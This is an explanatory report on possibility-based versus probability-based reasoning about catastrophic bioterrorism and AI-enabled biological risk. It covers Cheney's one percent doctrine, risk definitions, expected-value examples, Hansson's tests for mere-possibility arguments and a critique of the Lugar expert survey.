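# Worst-case and possibility-based reasoning in warnings about catastrophic bioterrorism and AI

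## Background: bioterrorism, AI and the parts of a risk argument

Possibility-based reasoning means treating the possibility of a disaster as sufficient reason to act, whatever its probability. Critics have accused American officials of reasoning this way about bioterrorism since 2001, and a related dispute now surrounds warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone make a biological weapon. In both disputes, people on both sides often use the central term, "risk", to mean different things.

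### Bioterrorism and contagion

INTERPOL's *Bioterrorism* defines bioterrorism as the intentional release of biological agents or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants, with the intent to intimidate or coerce a government or population for political or social ends. A biological agent is a disease-causing organism such as a bacterium or virus, and a toxin is a poison that an organism makes. The definition covers the 1984 attack in Oregon, in which a religious cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella, hoping to sway a local election. It would also cover an attempt to start a pandemic.

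Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, thinks the broad use of the word "bioterrorism" did harm. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) summarises his complaint that applying the word to every use of a biological weapon made it easy to credit terrorists with abilities that only state programmes had possessed. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, caused deaths.

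How many people an attack could kill depends heavily on whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax does not, according to the *Clinical Overview of Anthrax* from the CDC, the US public health agency, so the number of cases cannot exceed the number of people the released bacteria reach directly. Smallpox patients infect other people, who infect others in turn. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) gave smallpox its highest rating for person-to-person spread and gave anthrax a zero.

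*Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998) compares two outbreaks that show the difference. In 1979 a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax. Investigators confirmed 77 cases and 66 deaths, all among people who lived or worked in a narrow zone about four kilometres long. In 1972 a pilgrim brought smallpox home to Yugoslavia, and eleven friends and relatives caught it. Doctors recognised the disease four weeks after the pilgrim fell ill, and by then it had reached 150 people in widely separated parts of the country. The authorities vaccinated 20 million people and held about 10,000 in isolation. The outbreak ended with 175 cases and 35 deaths.

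The anthrax accident killed more people than the smallpox outbreak did. Contagion makes a worse outcome possible, but how bad an outbreak gets depends on immunity, luck, the response and how many people each patient infects. If each patient infects three others and nothing slows the spread, one case becomes 364 after five rounds of infection (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). If each infects ten, the total is 111,111. Leitenberg criticized Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise built around an imagined smallpox attack, because its designers assumed each patient would infect ten others, when the historical average was three. Still, the influenza of 1918, a natural epidemic, killed more than 50 million people, and no non-contagious agent has a comparable history.

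### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax, five of them died, and about 32,000 began taking antibiotics as a precaution. Officials closed congressional office buildings, and the New Jersey postal centre that handled the letters did not reopen until March 2005. A few letters had disrupted the government when the country was already expecting another attack, and for years nobody could say publicly who had sent them. Leitenberg writes in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that the US government then appropriated $64 billion for biological weapons prevention and defence, and that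 the office of Vice President Dick Cheney, the source of the "one percent doctrine", was the driving force behind the emphasis on bioterrorism.

The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could file charges. Leitenberg puts great weight on the sender's identity. The letters showed what a trained professional with laboratory access could do, whereas al-Qaeda's attempt to work with anthrax was incompetent and had barely begun when allied forces interrupted it in December 2001. On this reading, the letters are strong evidence that a lethal attack is possible but rather weak evidence about how often terrorist groups will manage one.

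### Why AI developers test for biological knowledge

Lack of skill has so far been one of the main things that kept violent groups from getting biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that non-state actors had lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic attack, but that this could change as biotechnology became more accessible and more people learned to use it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could bring about the same change because they can explain technical material, answer follow-up questions and help a user find mistakes. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore test new models for biological knowledge, and since 2025 some have added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would give serious help. They are trying to estimate *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to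 cause harm that comes from access to an AI system, compared with existing tools. For example, a model gives a person almost no uplift if it only repeats a textbook they already own.

Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same harmless stand-in task, one group with the model and one with only the internet. In a hypothetical study, if 20 percent of the internet group and 35 percent of the model group succeeded, the uplift on that task would be 15 percentage points. To estimate the probability of an attack from that figure, an analyst would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would try, and what else would stop them.

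### What a risk argument contains

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define *risk* as the full set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. Without the probabilities, it is a list of *hazards*. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

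In many disciplines, the standard technical meaning of "risk" is a single number, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). This report uses the other name for that quantity, *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

An argument about what to do must also include the available action, which neither definition covers. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses four variables: the consequences of a successful attack, its likelihood, the amount by which a security measure reduces the risk, and the measure's cost. Specifying the event and a time period brings the total to six parts. The table fills them in for an invented city.

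| Part | In the invented city |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A large attack with a non-contagious agent |
| Probability | 1 in 10,000 |
| Time period | Each year |
| Size of the harm | 20,000 deaths |
| Cost of acting | $3 million a year for medicines and trained staff |
| What the action would change | Half of those who would have died survive |

Suppose the city also faces a 1 in 100 chance each year of a small attack that would kill five people. The expected number of deaths per year is then:

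(1/100 × 5) + (1/10,000 × 20,000) = 0.05 + 2 = 2.05

Nearly all of the expected loss comes from an event that will almost certainly not happen this year. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the single number for a related reason, which is that it treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as equal. A city that loses two people every year has the same expected annual loss as a city with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing 20,000 people at once, but few people would call their situations the same.

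People leave out the time period more often than any other part, and it can greatly change the answer. The small attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in any one year. If that chance stays constant, it rises to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. One person may call the attack "unlikely" and another "likely" only because they have different periods in mind.

A sceptic may object that nobody can know such probabilities, because there have been too few attacks to estimate them from. Kaplan and Garrick answer by separating frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. To measure belief, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If a person is exactly as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, their probability for it is 0.632. On this view, scarce data is a reason to use probabilities,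 because they express partial knowledge. This gives the number a clear meaning, but the person who states it may still have very little to base it on.

### Possible, likely, worth guarding against

With the parts laid out, it is easier to separate three claims that speakers often run together.

Calling an attack possible means only that nothing known rules it out. A single past case is enough to show that an attack is possible, and sometimes a believable account of how one could happen is enough.

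*An attack is likely* means that its probability is high, say above one half, within some stated period.

*An attack is worth guarding against* means that a particular measure against it would do more good than the same money or effort spent elsewhere. This last claim depends on all six parts, and it can be true of a very unlikely attack.

The invented city is such a case. The large attack has about a 0.5 percent chance of happening there in the next fifty years, so residents can reasonably expect never to see it. The medicines and staff would still save one life a year on average (half of the two expected deaths) for $3 million. Mueller and Stewart report that analysts commonly value a life at $6 million to $7 million. By that standard the city should buy the medicines, and its health officer can recommend them while also saying that the attack will probably never come.

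If the yearly probability is instead one in a million and everything else stays the same, the programme costs $300 million for each life it saves. The attack is still possible and would kill as many people, but the mayor would do better to spend the money on almost anything else. Since the right decision changes while the attack remains possible, that possibility cannot settle whether to fund the programme.

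An attack can also be likely without justifying much spending to prevent it. The small attack is more likely than not to happen within a century, but a programme that prevented it entirely, at the same $3 million a year, would save one life every twenty years, at a cost of $60 million per life.

Mueller and Stewart applied this kind of calculation to American spending on domestic counterterrorism, which they estimated had risen by about $75 billion a year in the decade after September 2001. Even if the new spending halved the losses from terrorism, the country would have had to suffer about three attacks on the scale of September 11 every four years without any protection for the spending to pay for itself. They judged that rate implausible. Someone who disagrees can say which figure is wrong, and they also discuss whether deaths from terrorism should count for more than other deaths.

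### Possibility alone, or a probability

Much official argument about bioterrorism has not had this form. Leitenberg distinguishes a vulnerability assessment, of what an attack would do, from a threat assessment, of who is able and willing to carry one out. In 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, described "the current biological threat environment" by the effect an attack might have on a city like Providence, Rhode Island. Leitenberg replied that a modelled attack on Providence showed vulnerability and nothing about any actual threat. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Runge had described a hazard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticises assessments built on worst cases, but concedes that the approach is understandable, and to some extent necessary, where intelligence about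 adversaries is scarce.

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, describes a wider shift from asking what is probable to asking what is possible, and links it to a loss of confidence that anyone can know the future. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, mocked the resulting attitude as "let's speculate about what can possibly go wrong". The word "possibilistic" also has a milder use. *Possibilistic thinking*, which defends the idea, uses it to mean paying special attention to consequences without ignoring likelihood, on the ground that great disasters are too few to yield a useful statistical pattern. This milder approach still considers probability, unlike possibility-based reasoning as defined at the start.

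Defenders of worst-case reasoning have a serious point that the disaster that matters may be one nobody has thought to list. Kaplan and Garrick answered the same objection from critics of nuclear power. They accepted that every list of scenarios is incomplete, but observed that this holds for every course of action, including the alternatives to building reactors, so it cannot favour one course over another. Anyone who counts the unknown dangers of doing too little must also count those of acting. Leitenberg, for example, argues that the American biodefence response after 2001 made biological weapons more likely to spread. To deal with the incompleteness, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an entry for "other" scenarios and arguing openly about its probability.

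It matters whether a warning about terrorists or AI models rests on possibility alone or on a probability that someone could check, though checking is rarely simple. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that a biological attack will kill more than 100 people before the end of 2030. The absence of an attack would not prove the forecaster right, but readers can look at the forecaster's other 5 percent predictions, about one in twenty of which should have come true. They can also examine the basis for the number, including how many groups have tried, why they failed, and how much a given AI model would help an attacker. If a speaker warns only that terrorists could start a pandemic, readers have nothing comparable to examine, and even a century without such a pandemic would not show the warning to be mistaken.

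## Acting on mere possibility: the one percent doctrine

The best-known official statement of this kind of reasoning was about a nuclear weapon. In *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind places it in the White House Situation Room in November 2001. CIA director George Tenet was briefing Vice President Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice. Intelligence reports suggested that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar, Afghanistan.

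Cheney said that the country needed a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon, he said, the government would "have to treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind read out Cheney's explanation that this was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence" but about the response.

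These words come from Suskind's reconstruction of the meeting, and Cheney may have put it differently. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, a reviewer warned that re-creating long conversations from the memories of one or a few participants, in this case mainly Tenet, is extremely dangerous. The argument is still worth examining because many people have since attacked it and some have defended parts of it.

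### From one report to a general rule

As quoted, Cheney was talking about one danger and one piece of intelligence. Suskind's own wording is broader. In the passage read out on PBS, he applies the rule to a 1 percent chance of "the unimaginable coming true". In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind repeats Cheney's sentence and inserts an explanation that it meant, in essence, weapons of mass destruction reaching terrorists. Kakutani (2006), in *Personality, Ideology and Bush's Terror Wars*, quotes a version from the book that covers any chance of 1 percent or more that terrorists will get such a weapon. Since weapons of mass destruction include biological ones, the rule now covered anthrax and smallpox.

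Cheney was responding to a report of a meeting between particular people. The broader rule has a much weaker condition, that some terrorist might obtain some weapon by some route. Suskind notes that a small probability of this had existed for some time.

Suskind also argues, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), that the doctrine guided the policies that led to war in Iraq. The public record only partly fits this. Michigan Public (2007) replayed Cheney saying of Saddam Hussein, "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons", which is a confident claim about the evidence. The writer Charles Petzold (2006), in *Summer Reading*, suggested sarcastically that President Bush should have added a 1 percent caveat to such statements. Perhaps officials reasoned from possibility in private and claimed near-certainty in public, or perhaps they believed what they said,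 in which case Iraq is mainly an example of bad evidence.

### Testing the premises

Written out as an argument, the general rule looks like this:

1. The outcome is possible.
2. It is intolerable.
3. Conclusive evidence will come too late.
4. So the government should act as if the outcome were certain.

Strictly speaking, Cheney asked for more than possibility, since a 1 in 1,000 chance would not meet his threshold. But the threshold excludes nothing unless someone has to show that the chance reaches 1 percent, which requires the analysis that Cheney set aside. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* objects that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, so officials could act whenever they liked. Most disasters that people can imagine are far less likely than that, so the objection is literally wrong, but an official who merely asserts 1 percent is very hard to refute.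 The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012), an intelligence briefing, likewise points out that if the 1 percent is pure conjecture, the true figure could lie anywhere between zero and certainty.

Few people would dispute that a nuclear explosion in a city is intolerable, but the risk still has to be weighed. Furedi quotes the political theorist David Runciman, who objects that people who invoke precaution claim to be evaluating risks while insisting that some risks are not worth weighing at all. Runciman thinks this could make sense only if those risks were entirely outside human experience of danger. Wars and epidemics have killed millions of people, so even a terrible attack falls within that experience. The size of such an attack is a reason to accept large sacrifices to prevent it, but the response could also do intolerable harm.

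The claim about late evidence is the most persuasive of the three. In October 2002 Bush warned against waiting for "the smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) agrees that decision-makers should not ignore signs of danger just because they fall short of scientific proof. In Hansson's example, someone who has checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty can still reasonably refuse to let another person point it at their head and pull the trigger. When more is at stake, people rightly demand more confidence before they dismiss a danger.

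This justifies acting before there is proof, but not without an estimate of the risk. There is usually time to learn more between a first suspicion and a nuclear attack. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, all but one of the American intelligence agencies had judged that the country probably would not have a nuclear weapon until 2007 to 2009, according to a statement by the CIA (2003).

Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld also argued that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Whether that is true depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and that inspectors would find such a programme 80 percent of the time. Among 10,000 such countries, 100 would have a programme, and inspectors would miss 20 of them. They would also find nothing in the 9,900 without one. So if inspectors find nothing, the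 chance of a programme drops to 20 in 9,920, or about 0.2 percent. A careless search that found nothing would lower the chance much less.

Acting early can also prevent people from learning that a fear was groundless. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater might spread by converting ordinary water and so end life on Earth. If scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might never have discovered that polywater does not exist.

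### Treating 1 percent as 100 percent

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, but an official who treats the attack as certain counts 100,000, a hundred times as many. At $7 million a life, the upper end of the range that Mueller and Stewart report, a programme that halved the chance of the attack would be worth $3.5 billion, but the official would value it at $350 billion.

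The official will also get priorities wrong. Say there is a 50 percent chance of a second attack that would kill 20,000 people. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, ten times that of the first. If the official treats both as certain, the first looks five times worse than the second.

The doctrine also makes it hard to divide a limited budget. A government might face twenty unrelated threats, each with a 1 percent chance of coming true and each requiring $50 billion for a full response. Treating them all as certain would cost $1 trillion, although there is about an 82 percent chance that none of them will happen. With $100 billion, the government could respond fully to two threats and would have to neglect the other eighteen. It could not choose between them by likelihood, because the doctrine treats them all as certain.

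In practice, governments choose which unlikely threats to treat as certain. *Washington Monthly* pointed out that the Bush administration had plainly not treated every 1 percent threat as a certainty, and Petzold asked why the rule did not apply to catastrophic climate change. *Washington Monthly* concluded that the doctrine's real use was to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis. That claim about motive is hard to prove, but officials could easily use the doctrine this way, because they can apply it to almost anything and do so only sometimes.

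Treating a threat as certain also makes investigating it look pointless. Suppose a threat has a 1 percent chance of being real, a full response costs $20 billion, and a $100 million inquiry would establish in time whether the threat is real. Investigating first costs $300 million on average, which is the $100 million for the inquiry plus 1 percent of the $20 billion. An official who already regards the threat as certain would skip the inquiry and spend the $20 billion. The Soufan Center adds that once a government has spent billions on a response, such as building fences, its analysts feel pressure to justify the expense. The same briefing says the doctrine was still influencing American missile defence in 2012. That programme had cost $35 billion by then, and had failed 7 of 15 highly controlled tests by 2011.

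### What Cheney got right

A 1 percent chance of catastrophe can still justify substantial action. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), who criticises the rule in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, accepts this and notes that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1 percent chance of catching. In the example above, eliminating the 1 percent threat would be worth up to $7 billion, so an official who refused to spend anything until the attack was more likely than not would be making a serious mistake. Cheney was therefore right to reject "a preponderance of evidence" as the standard for acting, but he should not have treated a 1 percent chance as a certainty.

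Vaccination makes sense at such low probabilities because vaccines are cheap and rarely do harm. Paulos contrasts this with a doctor who orders chemotherapy for a woman with a sore throat and fatigue because she has at least a 1 percent chance of cancer. If the chance is exactly 1 percent, 99 out of 100 such patients would undergo chemotherapy without having cancer. Paulos likens military action to the chemotherapy because its consequences are terrible and irrevocable.

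*Washington Monthly* argues that acting firmly on thin evidence was understandable in the autumn of 2001, when further attacks seemed likely, American intelligence was nearly blind, and credible reports suggested that al-Qaeda might be on its way to making weaponised anthrax. It criticises Bush and Cheney for not having changed their approach a year later, when they knew much more about the threat. On this view, a low threshold for action may be a sensible emergency measure so long as officials keep revising their estimate of the threat.

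### Clarke's defence and Furedi's attack

The sociologist Lee Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, argues that people should do more worst-case thinking, which emphasises consequences over probabilities. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says he wants to use possibilistic thinking "to balance probabilistic thinking", not to replace it. Airline passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what happens if an aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both.

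Clarke's other example is life insurance, which people buy although they will probably not die today. This is a good argument against ignoring unlikely losses, but it also counts against the one percent doctrine. A person who treated death this year as certain would pay almost $500,000 for a year's cover of $500,000, and real buyers pay far less. They usually pay somewhat more than the expected payout because losing a parent's income could ruin a family. Clarke has a point here, since a simple sum of expected losses doesn't account for how much worse ruin is than a smaller loss.

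Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, fits Clarke's case less well. Clarke blames officials for a failure of imagination but also calls the disaster "predictable and predicted". Engineers already had ways to stop the flooding, and social scientists could say how many residents would not leave. Officials who had taken these ordinary forecasts seriously would have prepared.

Clarke wants governments to move resources to neighbourhoods, workplaces and churches, and to plan for the people who would become essential in a disaster, such as undertakers in an influenza epidemic or first-grade teachers when a toxic cloud approaches a city. These measures are far from pre-emptive war, and they help in many different disasters, so the case for them does not depend on the probability of any single one.

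Furedi believes that worst-case thinking does damage whatever its advocates intend. Clarke writes that risks look safe when people think in probabilities and that "horrendous scenarios appear" when they think in possibilities. Furedi replies that probability analysis does not inherently make the future look safe, while worst-case thinking is designed to highlight the worst. He argues that people who dwell on what they cannot know feel helpless, and that a society that expects catastrophe does much of the terrorists' work for them. He finds the same habit among environmentalists and supporters of the Iraq war, and cites Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, who noticed that Bush's language closely matched that of European environmental regulators.

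The main example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and Furedi regards the alarm as a delusion, encouraged by consultants who were selling repairs. The example is weaker than it looks because one would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger was trivial or the repairs worked. Telling which was true would require comparing places that spent heavily with places that did little.

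Furedi also defines precautionary warnings too broadly by including a 2008 warning to Congress that a biological attack was likely by 2013. That warning gave a likelihood and a date, so it could turn out to be wrong.

### When acting is dangerous too

*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) calls the one percent doctrine one of the clearest examples of worst-case thinking. Schneier objects more directly that such thinking puts an impossible burden of proof on one side, by requiring anyone who proposes an action to show that the nightmare cannot happen. The same demand could equally be made of anyone who opposes the action. Saddam Hussein might use nuclear weapons if the United States did not invade Iraq, but an invasion might destabilise the Middle East and lead to widespread violence and death. The symmetry objection is that the possibility of catastrophe supports both sides, because acting could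 conceivably cause one too.

Hansson (2005) states the objection more precisely in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, defining a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that a course of action will have certain consequences. In its negative version, the argument is that A can lead to B, B should not happen, and therefore A should not happen. Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, he should listen to someone who says that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. He would lose nothing by putting the pistol down, and doing so could not lead to a comparable disaster.

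Hansson proposes two tests for harder cases. In the *test of alternative effects*, one checks whether the same course of action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. In the *test of alternative causes*, one checks whether the feared outcome, or one just as bad, is at least as plausible if people avoid that course of action.

In the argument for war, A is leaving Iraq alone and B is a nuclear attack. One alternative effect of A is that inspectors might have had time to find out whether Iraq had any weapons. One alternative cause of B is that al-Qaeda might have obtained a weapon elsewhere even after an invasion, and the Kandahar report itself pointed to Pakistan. Another is the regional violence that Schneier mentions.

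The same applies to defence against biological attack. A government that trains more scientists to handle dangerous agents may save lives in an epidemic, but it also increases the number of people able to carry out an attack. The anthrax letters, which the Justice Department attributed to an army scientist, are evidence that this risk is real.

The symmetry objection supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes think. As Hansson notes, if the opposing possibilities are equally urgent, the original argument fails, but the opposite conclusion does not follow. The possibilities are also not always equally urgent. One might also object that judging which outcome is "less plausible" brings probability back under another name. Hansson answers that the test needs no estimate, because it applies even when nobody can tell which outcome is more plausible. The "less plausible" clause is meant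 to stop people from arguing from bare possibility when they have better information.

### Sorting serious possibilities from idle ones

Almost any decision could conceivably lead to disaster, so people need a way to decide which possibilities deserve attention. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson offers four informal criteria for doing this when nobody can yet specify the danger.

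One of Hansson's criteria for taking a mere possibility seriously is asymmetry, meaning that one option carries much more uncertainty than the other. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it, and nobody has a reason to worry more about one than the other. Releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one is different, because it brings far more uncertainty than not releasing it. Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient.

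Another is novelty. Some physicists feared that powerful particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They dismissed the idea after noting that particles from space constantly strike the planet with energies as high or higher.

The remaining two are whether the effects are limited in space or time, and whether the action disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that people may be unable to restore.

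Hansson designed these criteria for new technologies, but they also help in assessing biological weapons. Anthrax is more limited in space than smallpox, which travellers can carry abroad. An engineered pathogen would be more novel than either, so past outbreaks would be a poorer guide to it. An invasion also looks dangerous by these criteria, because it disturbs a complex political system and is hard to reverse.

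These tests cannot determine which of two serious possibilities should take priority. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, makes them part of a longer procedure that also involves searching for possibilities that point in different directions, evaluating them scientifically, which may refute some, and finally looking for a decision that people could still defend in retrospect. Even so, when both sides of an argument pass the tests, someone has to judge how likely each outcome is.

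### If the probability were a hundred times lower

A warning about what could happen is sometimes shorthand for a better argument, one based on probability. In one of Hansson's examples, a speaker tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that the newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. The speaker then explains that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, whereas the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain.

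One can make that challenge simply by asking whether the recommendation would change if the probability were a hundred times lower. For the smoker, the chance of an early death would fall from one in two to one in 200, and the advice to quit would be much less pressing. A factor of a hundred suits the one percent doctrine because treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty exaggerates the danger a hundredfold.

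The table shows whether a programme that would halve the probability of the earlier attack, which would kill 100,000 people, would be worth buying at three prices. A life is again valued at $7 million.

| Cost of the programme | Probability 1 in 10,000 (benefit $35 million) | Probability 1 in 100 (benefit $3.5 billion) | Treated as certain (benefit $350 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Worth buying | Worth buying | Worth buying |
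| $1 billion | Not worth buying | Worth buying | Worth buying |
| $100 billion | Not worth buying | Not worth buying | Worth buying |

Someone who recommends the $20 million programme can justify it at either probability because it is cheap. Someone who recommends the $1 billion programme has to defend the probability estimate, because the advice depends on it. Someone who would fund the $100 billion programme at any probability above zero is reasoning from possibility alone.

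Read literally, Cheney's rule makes the response depend on probability, but the change is abrupt, with a full response required at 1 percent and none at 0.9 percent. Under the broader version, if suspicion alone is enough to trigger a response, nobody has to state a probability, so there is no estimate that could be lowered to change the decision.

After the report from Kandahar, questioning the scientists was probably worthwhile whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Invading a country because of a similar suspicion is much harder to justify at either probability, and anyone who thinks 1 in 100 is enough needs a good reason to believe the chance is not 1 in 10,000.

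## "Not if but when": undated claims and dated forecasts

Asking whether advice would change at a lower probability works only if the speaker has given a probability for some period. People who say that an attack is "not a question of if but when" have named no period, and experts and officials have made much the same claim about biological weapons in other words. In 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, wrote that "terrorists will use weapons of mass destruction if allowed the opportunity". An appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) cites the line from a Canadian government report that reprinted it. In October 2009 the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had created, wrote in *The Clock Is Ticking* that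 "the clock continues ticking and we are now closer to a possible attack". The astronomer Martin Rees (2021), in *Wagering on catastrophe*, written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, describes the risk in biotechnology "that if something can be done, someone, somewhere, will do it".

Each of these claims contains a hedge, such as "possible" or "if allowed the opportunity". Even without the hedges, no number of years without a catastrophe could contradict them, and the reason is arithmetical.

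### Why an undated warning cannot fail

Suppose an attack has the same probability *p* every year, and what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one attack in *n* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For any *p* above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *n* grows, and it does so faster when *p* is larger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities. The table shows the cumulative risk over longer periods if each yearly figure stays constant.

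| Period | Chance of at least one event at 0.3% a year | Chance of at least one event at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% | 14% |
| 50 years | 14% | 53% |
| 100 years | 26% | 78% |
| 500 years | 78% | 99.9% |

At 1.5 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 46 years, within the lifetime of most people now alive. At 0.3 percent, it takes about 231 years. If the yearly chance were one in a million, it would take about 693,000 years, and "not if but when" would still be true. A health official deciding whether to buy medicines that expire after ten years needs to know whether the chance of using them is 3 percent, 14 percent or practically nothing, and the slogan is consistent with all three.

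"Not if but when" may not even be true, because the formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes, and better vaccines, faster detection or tighter laboratory security could lower it. Suppose the risk starts at 1.5 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, so that the second year's risk is 1.425 percent. The chance that an attack ever happens is then only about 26 percent. That chance approaches certainty only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Someone who says "when" is therefore assuming that defences will never improve fast enough to keep that sum limited, which is a substantial claim that they should defend.

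### The Lugar survey

Lugar also collected dated forecasts, which could later be checked. In late 2004 and early 2005 his office asked 132 specialists in weapons and national security how likely various attacks were within five and ten years, and 85 took part. The biological questions concerned "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities".

| | Next 5 years | Next 10 years |
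|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 83 | 79 |
| Range of answers | 0 to 89% | 0 to 100% |
| Median | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 19.7% | 32.6% |

The medians are consistent with each other. A 10 percent chance in each of two five-year periods amounts to 19 percent over ten years, so the middle expert seems to have assumed a steady risk of about 2 percent a year. The means are much higher because a minority of experts gave very high numbers.

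*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reanalyses the survey and gives the fullest criticism of it. Lugar and his staff had picked people they knew, so the results describe an elite circle and cannot be generalised to the whole profession. More seriously, the staff did not ask the experts how they had reached their numbers. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from the published charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8 percent of the variation, and nobody knows what explains the rest. About three times as many answers fell between 50 and 59 percent as in the ranges on either side. Many of the experts in that range probably answered "50 percent", which can be a considered estimate or a way of saying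 "I have no idea".

The survey report also called a biological attack within five years "slightly more likely" than a nuclear one, based on averages of 19.7 and 16.4 percent. Booker and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

They had particular trouble with the survey's most dramatic finding, that the combined risk of an attack with some weapon of mass destruction was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. They could find no combination of the averages or medians that produced those figures. The staff may have taken the medians for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attack, treated the four as independent, and rounded up the result, which is a 48 percent chance of at least one attack over five years and 67 percent over ten. If so, the weak point is the assumption of independence, because the existence of a terrorist group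 capable of one such attack makes the others more likely. This correlation would make the combined risk lower than the calculation suggests.

Lugar had warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but few people who used it repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and the middle of 2023. Only 14 criticised its methods or results, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied, arguably the most informative result. Some writers misread the numbers. According to Baxter and colleagues, the environmental group Bellona announced a 70 percent chance of a *nuclear* terrorist act, when that figure covered all four kinds of weapon. A homeland security library reported that the likelihood of an attack would *increase* by 30 to 40 percent.

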